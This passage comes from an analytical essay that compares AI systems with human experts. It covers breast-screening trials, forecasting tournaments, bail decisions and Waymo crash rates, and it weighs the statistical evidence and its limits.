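The rate varies even more between diseases. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, by Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), puts the average for a group of dangerous diseases at about 11%, but doctors miss roughly 1.5% of heart attacks and 62% of spinal abscesses. An AI that missed 5% of each would miss over three times as many heart attacks as doctors do, but less than a tenth as many spinal abscesses. Whether "AI beats doctors" at diagnosis in general is therefore too broad a question for a hospital to ask.

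Premise 1 therefore holds for diagnosis, but none of these studies tested whether an AI would have diagnosed the missed cases correctly. Microsoft's study compared an AI alone with doctors alone, but it used published puzzle cases, and the doctors couldn't consult books or colleagues. The best evidence from real patients comes from a trial with a different design.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

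MASAI is a randomised trial of AI in the Swedish breast-screening programme. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the AI group, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to look at. So MASAI compared two radiologists working without AI to one or two working with it, and did not test AI reading mammograms alone.

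The latest results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round was due. This is a much better test than counting the cancers found at screening. A programme can push that count up by finding tumours that would never have troubled anyone, but a woman with an interval cancer has a disease that screening failed to catch in time. (Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, since some are invisible on the first mammogram or grow afterwards.)

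The trial randomised 105,934 women. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, a result that met the trial's test for being no worse than standard screening. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and screening with it found 29% more cancers.

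Some reports overstate the trial's result. ecancer, a cancer news service, says that AI-supported screening reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which is the difference between rates of 1.76 and 1.55. In groups of this size, those rates amount to about 93 and 82 women, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial does firmly show that a screening service can hand much of its second reading to an AI without missing noticeably more cancers.

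The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and about 6.4 with it, an increase of 1.4, yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Randomisation should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier gave those women valuable time. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to treatment those women didn't need. ecancer reports that many of the additional cancers were clinically relevant and that fewer women in the AI group later developed aggressive or advanced cancers. This suggests that a good part of the gain is real, though longer follow-up would be needed to show how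 much.

MASAI used a demanding human baseline, a pair of radiologists doing their normal work rather than a lone reader under odd conditions. But it measured the errors of radiologists and AI working together, while premise 2 of the human-baseline objection is about the AI's own errors. A hospital that cited MASAI to justify removing its radiologists would be relying on an arrangement the trial never tested. Two years is also too short to show whether radiologists who rely on the AI gradually lose their own skill.

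### Tetlock's experts

Political analysts face little of the checking that doctors do, because their predictions are often too vague to be proved wrong. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He began collecting predictions that events could prove right or wrong, eventually gathering tens of thousands from 284 experts, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, sums them up by saying that specialists were barely more predictive than "dart-throwing chimps". As in Meehl's work, the experts also failed to beat crude rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue.

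Tetlock's later work complicates premise 1. In forecasting tournaments, he identified a small group of people who predicted well, whom he called superforecasters. A comparison of AI with human analysts therefore has at least three possible baselines: credentialed experts, ordinary members of the public and superforecasters.

### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, scores AI systems and people on the same scale. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 100, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 50. Harford reports that in October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning a little over 61. The superforecasters' score is still far below 100; a person would earn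 it by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on which AI system is compared with which forecaster. The best AI systems clearly beat ordinary forecasters and match superforecasters, while an untuned language model does slightly worse than ordinary forecasters and much worse than superforecasters. A firm that reads about the best systems and then asks a general chatbot for forecasts is using a different, less accurate kind of system.

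*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported the first of these ties, with results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. By July 2026 several systems had tied with superforecasters, including ones from Google DeepMind, xAI and Cassi AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model check the reasoning. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Those questions often concern one-off events, so a forecaster can't answer them just by looking up how often similar things happened before.

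Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone, and hardly updated them, whereas the AI systems answer new questions with the latest models. The Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also points out that superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. The company has an obvious commercial interest here, but its complaint about teams is a good one, and doctors made the same complaint about Microsoft's study.

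The other objection is that AI forecasters may be copying people. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, followed those prices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. An AI that repeats a market price is relying on the judgment of the people who made the bets. In an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August demonstrably beat the prices they were shown. Those forecasters included both Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so the finding is no reason to rank the people above the machine.

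Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. In that test, the AI matched the market, which superforecasters beat. Their lead was notable in September 2025, when they were 100% sure of a cut, the market put the probability in the low 90s, and the bank cut rates. One correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence, though, because a reckless forecaster would have made it too. A record of beating the market over many decisions would be much stronger evidence, and Good Judgment says its forecasters have one.

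### A live contest

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the worst of these problems, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 round gave ten professional forecasters with strong records three days for each of 99 questions and let them see and discuss one another's predictions. The AI systems had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best AI systems by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 would not affect the selection. It then combined the AI systems' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another.

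For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. That is like giving a 41% chance to something that happened when the professionals had given it 50%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, puts the latest score at −0.26, which is like 49.9% against 50%.

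With this many questions, chance could have moved the score by about 6 points in either direction, so the bots might be slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals. The large human lead of 2025 is gone, but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer round, down from nine of ten in the spring.

Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork is much weaker against this result because the professionals could confer. But the bots were also a carefully chosen team, and the score dropped to −12.08 when Wilson combined all 274 bots. Adding more AI systems helps less than adding more people might, perhaps because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found this tendency in three older models.

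Other contests have had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in an open Metaculus tournament in August. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and he calls such tournaments exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. He explains the change by saying that human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut because the full analysis would take too long, while an AI can do a week of that analysis in half an hour. In one case, the analysis included reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

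### What analysts do besides forecasting

Most of these questions resolve within months, and all have checkable answers. Analysts often have to predict what would happen if a government adopted some policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Institute thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

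Even a good conditional forecast may mislead a minister. Suppose the economy tends to do badly after a certain party wins. The party may have won because the economy was already failing, so the forecast can be right while the policy advice people draw from it is wrong. Since nobody can rerun an election, the Institute is studying the problem with a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

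Both people and AI systems do badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI solved one in November. Since both kinds of forecaster failed, this gives no reason to prefer the human one.

Harford has a different reservation, that the value of a forecast often lies partly in the work of making it. Officials who spend a day arguing through scenarios learn how a crisis might unfold, which they don't learn by reading a probability off a screen. Accuracy scores don't measure this lost learning, which a ministry can ignore if it wants only the number but not if it wants its staff to think better.

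### Where premises 1 and 2 hold

Both premises are most secure for the kind of task Meehl studied, predicting a person's later behaviour or health from recorded facts. People often get these predictions wrong, and a simple formula usually does slightly better. The gain is small enough that a hospital or university could reasonably choose between human judgment and a formula based on cost or ease of use.

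In medicine, premise 1 holds broadly, but researchers have to show premise 2 one condition at a time. AI alone has outperformed generalists working alone on difficult written cases. In Swedish breast screening, radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it and needed far less time. This is a strong argument for using AI alongside radiologists, but it doesn't test how well AI performs on real patients without them.

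For short-range political and economic questions, premise 1 holds for ordinary experts, and the best AI systems err less than most people. Premise 2 fails as written against superforecasters, because it requires a lower error rate and the AI systems only tie with them. That may matter little to a buyer, since Alexander says a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. For most organisations, the realistic alternative to the AI is an ordinary analyst or no forecast at all.

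## Judges compared with algorithms, and the outcomes nobody sees

Unlike forecasters in a tournament, judges who set bail often never learn whether they were right. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. To decide, the judge must predict whether the defendant would return to court if released. In many other places, judges also predict whether the defendant would commit a new crime. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call this kind of prediction difficult even for judges with long experience. If the judge releases the defendant, what happens next shows whether the prediction was right. If the judge orders detention, the jail brings the defendant to court, and nobody finds out what they would have done if released.

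Many American courts now give judges a risk score to help them decide. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use such tools. Without a tool, the paper adds, the decision rests on the judge's own discretion, which is what premise 4 of the human-baseline objection assumes. Before-and-after figures can't show whether judges or algorithms predict better. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state adopted an algorithmic assessment in 2017, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms to prosecution.

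### Ten defendants

Suppose a judge hears ten defendants, releases seven and jails three. Two of the seven miss their court dates. An algorithm would also have jailed three: one of the two who missed court, one who appeared, and one of the three the judge jailed. It would have released the other two the judge jailed.

The judge's choices led to two missed court dates. The algorithm's choices would have led to one, plus any that those two jailed defendants would have missed. The algorithm does better than the judge if both would have appeared, and worse if neither would have. Researchers can't tell from the court's records which is true, however many cases the records contain. This is called the selective labels problem. Researchers see an outcome only for people who received a certain decision, and the judges under evaluation made those decisions. The hospital example avoids this problem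 because a clinician and an AI can both read the same scan, and neither reading changes whether the finding is there.

Researchers can assume what the jailed defendants would have done, but the failure rate then depends on the assumption. If all three would have appeared in court, the rate for the whole group is 20%. If none would have, it is 50%. Counting only the seven released defendants, two of whom failed to appear, gives 29%.

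Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tried those three methods and two more on 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. One of the added methods gives more weight to released defendants of a kind that judges usually detain, and the other copies the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. They trained three types of model with each method and found that the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, but nobody can check which method is right.

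Copying outcomes from similar defendants goes wrong if judges act on information missing from the data, even though it sounds like the most sensible method. Two men may have the same age, charge and criminal record, but the judge has read threatening messages that only one of them sent. If the judge jails that man and releases the other, who behaves well, a researcher using this method will assume the jailed man would have behaved well too, and conclude that the algorithm could safely have released both.

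### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided much of the problem of unseen outcomes. They trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases to predict misconduct from recorded facts. The algorithm builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw a similar mix of defendants.

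Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. An algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and jails the riskiest ten. If six of those ten were among the 18 who missed court, 80 defendants remain released, of whom 12 missed court. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with two fewer people missing court, and the researchers know the outcome for all 90 defendants it ranked because the lenient judge released them.

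The comparison works only if the two groups of defendants are alike, which random assignment makes likely. The algorithm also gets some human help, because the lenient judge picked the first ten people to jail, possibly using information that the algorithm lacked, and the algorithm picked only the next ten. A better result for the algorithm shows that it is better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail next, which is a narrower skill than deciding all 100 cases.

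New York's judges were rather bad at choosing whom to jail. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest remaining defendants. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Among high-risk people, they were most likely to release those whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have led to less misconduct than the judges did, much as Goldberg's equations outperformed the clinicians they copied.

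In simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. The word "crime" is misleading here because the main measure was failure to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure does not mean a quarter fewer robberies.

These figures also depend on stronger assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does. The algorithm has to release some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and random assignment provides no outcomes for those people. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ran the simulation under a range of assumptions about how much riskier such defendants might be than their records suggest. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the algorithm's choices, but judges often overrule risk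 scores. I put more weight on the finding that judges rank defendants poorly than on the exact size of the gains.

### Aims other than prediction

These comparisons assume that a judge is trying only to predict. Suppose a judge releases a single mother with a 40% chance of missing court and jails a man with a 35% chance. If only missed court dates count, the judge has made a mistake. But the judge may have estimated both risks correctly and decided that jailing the mother would do more harm. Researchers use the term "omitted payoffs" for aims that their comparison leaves out. The problem is worse in sentencing, where judges also consider retribution and deterrence. A judge who gives a long sentence to a murderer who is unlikely to reoffend may have predicted the risk correctly.

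Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by studying bail, where the law required judges to consider only risk. Judges might still have been more lenient with defendants who had jobs or families, but the algorithm's gains remained when the researchers checked for this.

Judges can also disagree about how to weigh one kind of error against another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe stricter judges as more concerned about releasing someone who commits a crime, and lenient ones as more concerned about jailing someone who wouldn't. Two judges could agree on every defendant's risk and still release different numbers of people. Premise 5 of the objection, that outcomes are what matter, doesn't determine how many needless detentions are worth one avoided crime.

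Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data using weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved on the judges' decisions, but the results of letting it decide every case were ambiguous and depended on the value placed on different outcomes. This supports premise 2 for some decisions by some judges, a weaker result than the headline figures from the same data suggest.

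### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but can overrule the recommendation. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

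Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who overruled the algorithm only out of leniency would then match it, so any difference in performance reflects skill at predicting misconduct.

The researchers still had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, which they did by comparing judges. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. If that trend continues in a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see it in 14%. The researchers repeated this for many risk scores and got similar results with several ways of extending the trend. The method depends on the trend continuing among people whom few judges release, which is plausible but hard to verify.

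About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to pick their overrides by flipping a coin.

But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to come from information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, these judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to jail unrelated, low-risk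 defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so the successful group is only about six people. Angelova and colleagues allowed for chance when they estimated the group's size, but any description of what six judges have in common is tentative. A court would also struggle to pick them out in advance, because their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

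Premise 2 therefore holds for the typical judge in that city but not for the best ones. A defendant assigned to one of the best judges would be worse off if the court handed the decision to the algorithm, and a policy based on the average would not account for that loss.

### How well the tools predict

Researchers usually measure a risk tool by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who went on to misbehave than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the ten-defendant example, two released people missed court and five appeared, so there are ten ways to pair someone who missed court with someone who appeared. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 would rank seven of those pairs correctly.

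Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six American pretrial tools that found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. That is clearly better than guessing, but given one defendant who had the predicted outcome, such as reoffending, and one who did not, the tools still rank the two wrongly more than a quarter of the time. Plain accuracy would look more impressive but be less informative, because if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts good behaviour for everybody is right more than 95% of the time.

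An AUC of 0.7 doesn't show that a tool predicts better than a judge, because judges don't usually give defendants numerical scores, and nobody can observe what the people they jail would have done if released. A court also can't use the figure to decide how high a risk justifies detention. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on where the police look, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates.

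Most of the tools are also old-fashioned. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court or parole system, Pennsylvania's parole board, using a more advanced machine-learning tool. More complex models might not help much, because the usual inputs are a few facts such as age and criminal history.

Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. In some experiments, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as a tool that used the same facts. But in one of these, participants learned after each guess whether they were right. Bail judges don't get that feedback, and people did considerably worse in experiments without it. The participants also received a list of the relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports and lawyers' arguments.

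A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, favoured the judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation. The judge could release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail. Without the recommendation, the judge required cash in 25% of cases, while the tool would have recommended it in 36%.

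The researchers needed to compare the judge and the tool only where they disagreed, since when both make the same decision they are right or wrong together. In about 21% of cases the judge accepted a signature and the tool would have demanded cash, so the defendant's behaviour was on record. In another 9% the judge demanded cash and the tool would not have. Nobody saw how those defendants would have behaved without the demand for cash, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. They found that the tool alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The tool tended to demand cash from people who would have behaved well without it.

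Some of that deficit may come from strictness rather than poor prediction. The main comparison counted a needless demand for cash as equal to a missed offence. Only 5% of defendants were involved in new violent crime, so a tool that recommends cash more often will usually score worse in that comparison, even if it ranks defendants well. Officials could make the recommendations more lenient by changing the formula that turns scores into decisions. The Wisconsin result doesn't contradict the New York and mid-Atlantic studies, which tested different algorithms and compared them with judges at the same release rate. But it shows that a court can adopt a tool with real predictive power and get worse decisions than its judge already makes.

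### Judges who disagree with each other

Defenders of algorithms often point to noise among judges. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's decisions, using facts such as age, pending cases and previous warrants. For 17 of the 21, the tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions that remained after the researchers set aside cases no good tree could explain.

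But the magistrates followed different rules from one another. When Manchanda and colleagues matched pairs of similar cases, a single magistrate decided both the same way about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The 55% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all the cases, and two people deciding at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative and suggests that a defendant's chances depend heavily on who hears the case.

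Unlike the insurance underwriters, two magistrates who disagree may differ only in how much risk they will accept. The study had no data on how defendants later behaved, so it can't show which magistrates predicted well.

The cases that the researchers set aside, about 18% of the total, offer some support for the magistrates. The researchers read the records for 100 of them and found an explanation each time. Some cases involved clerical errors. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or details of the offence that the database left out, such as the severity of an assault. An algorithm using the same database would have missed those facts.

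The best-known evidence of noise in judges' decisions is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a food break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges harsher. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the cases did not come in random order, because prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to win parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner later showed that judges could produce much of the pattern by avoiding long cases near the end of a session, since favourable rulings take longer. Hunger may still play some part, but premise 1 doesn't depend on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though the cases were randomly assigned.

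### Language models as judges

Unlike risk tools, which only predict behaviour, a language model can read a case file and write a ruling. In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in place of the Wisconsin judge, and it classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. Models have improved so much since then that this result is mainly of historical interest.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the practical written part, where they cited provisions incorrectly and argued weakly. When other models marked the answers, their marks often differed from those of the official examiners. People must reach the pass mark to join the chamber, so it is a kind of human baseline. Newer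 models may well reach it.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how models acting as judges respond to advocates who are trying to win, which passing an exam wouldn't show. Models of differing ability argue as the advocates before 20 model configurations acting as judges. A court should worry if the better advocate wins regardless of who has the better case. Good lawyers sway human judges too, so a fair comparison would give human and model judges the same arguments.

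*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and more recent models 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard used in much of the law. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied far less. That consistency looks like an advantage in bail decisions, but when a question divides the public, near-unanimous answers from models can give a false impression that the answer is obvious.

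Legal questions such as whether conduct was reasonable also have no later event against which to check the answer. Bail predictions are at least partly testable because a released defendant may fail to appear. As with the experts' readings of knee X-rays, a model scored against people's answers can never be shown to surpass them. Premise 2 therefore has no clear meaning here until someone specifies what a legal error is. A litigant may claim a right to a human decision regardless.

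## Drivers compared with driverless cars

A car crash is much easier to recognise than a legal error, and driving is where the human-baseline objection has its best data. Most of the data concern Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, so the figures describe the AI's own driving and not the work of a person and an AI together, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. (Waymo staff can still advise a car remotely when it meets something confusing.)

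### Counting the same kind of crash

Driverless-car companies and ordinary drivers report different sets of crashes. Until June 2025, American rules required companies to report almost any contact, including one case where a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even then. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police.

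Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to remove this difference in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. They took the federal crash reports of all driverless-car companies from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two more with unusable descriptions.

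That left 736 crashes. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and left the scene probably didn't. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

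Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without one, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. People driving in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, based on about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%.

The result depends heavily on the filter. Before filtering, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate. That comparison is unfair because it counts every scrape by a Waymo but only the human crashes that reached the police. But the filter relies on a judgment about written descriptions, some of them vague or partly redacted, and that judgment moves Waymo's crash rate from nearly twice the human rate to far below it.

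The judgment would have to be very wrong to eliminate Waymo's advantage, though. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 crashes that the researchers filtered out belonged in the count. To check their filtering, they looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes they had excluded across all companies and found them in 16%. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 4.06.

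### The results by city

The gap varied a good deal from place to place:

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
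| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure in IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. Two crashes in so few miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the Austin figure is no evidence either way.

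The San Francisco data include enough crashes for a meaningful comparison, but Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. Dense city streets usually have more crashes per mile, so the 35% difference may understate Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

The types of crash also differed. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% lower than people's. They were also hit from behind less often, even though cautious cars might be expected to be hit more. This happened 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, although chance could just about explain that difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than people's, but that is based on only three crashes. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

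### Slow streets, empty cars and average drivers

Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to ordinary streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so it isn't clear how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets.

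The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which helps to explain why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers'. Avoiding injuries this way is a real benefit, though it doesn't reflect better driving. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers on board. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers did, the reduction would be roughly 74%.

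Empty trips also add traffic, which a rate per mile doesn't capture. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public. On their figures, though, total crashes would rise only if Waymo's cars drove more than three miles for every human mile they replaced.

The human baseline here is the average driver, so Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a car "safe". The figures also don't show whether Waymo would meet Britain's higher standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It says the same about taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The lack of a crash rate for these professional drivers is a more serious gap for premise 4 of the objection, because many passengers would otherwise ride with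 one of them.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

### Waymo's figures for 271 million miles

In a post dated 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported results for a much larger distance, the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the surface streets of those areas. By comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (about 183 instead of 1,024), 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused serious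 injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

Austin no longer looks unusual. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but this measure is narrower than the one Teoh and colleagues used.

Waymo accounts for unreported human crashes by raising the human crash rate, whereas the IIHS researchers filtered the driverless cars' crashes. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which means about 100 happen for every 68 that the police record, so Waymo increases the human rate of injury crashes by nearly half. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Waymo has no good estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so it doesn't correct the other two headline figures.

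The comparison also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first number would understate the human rate by about 40%.

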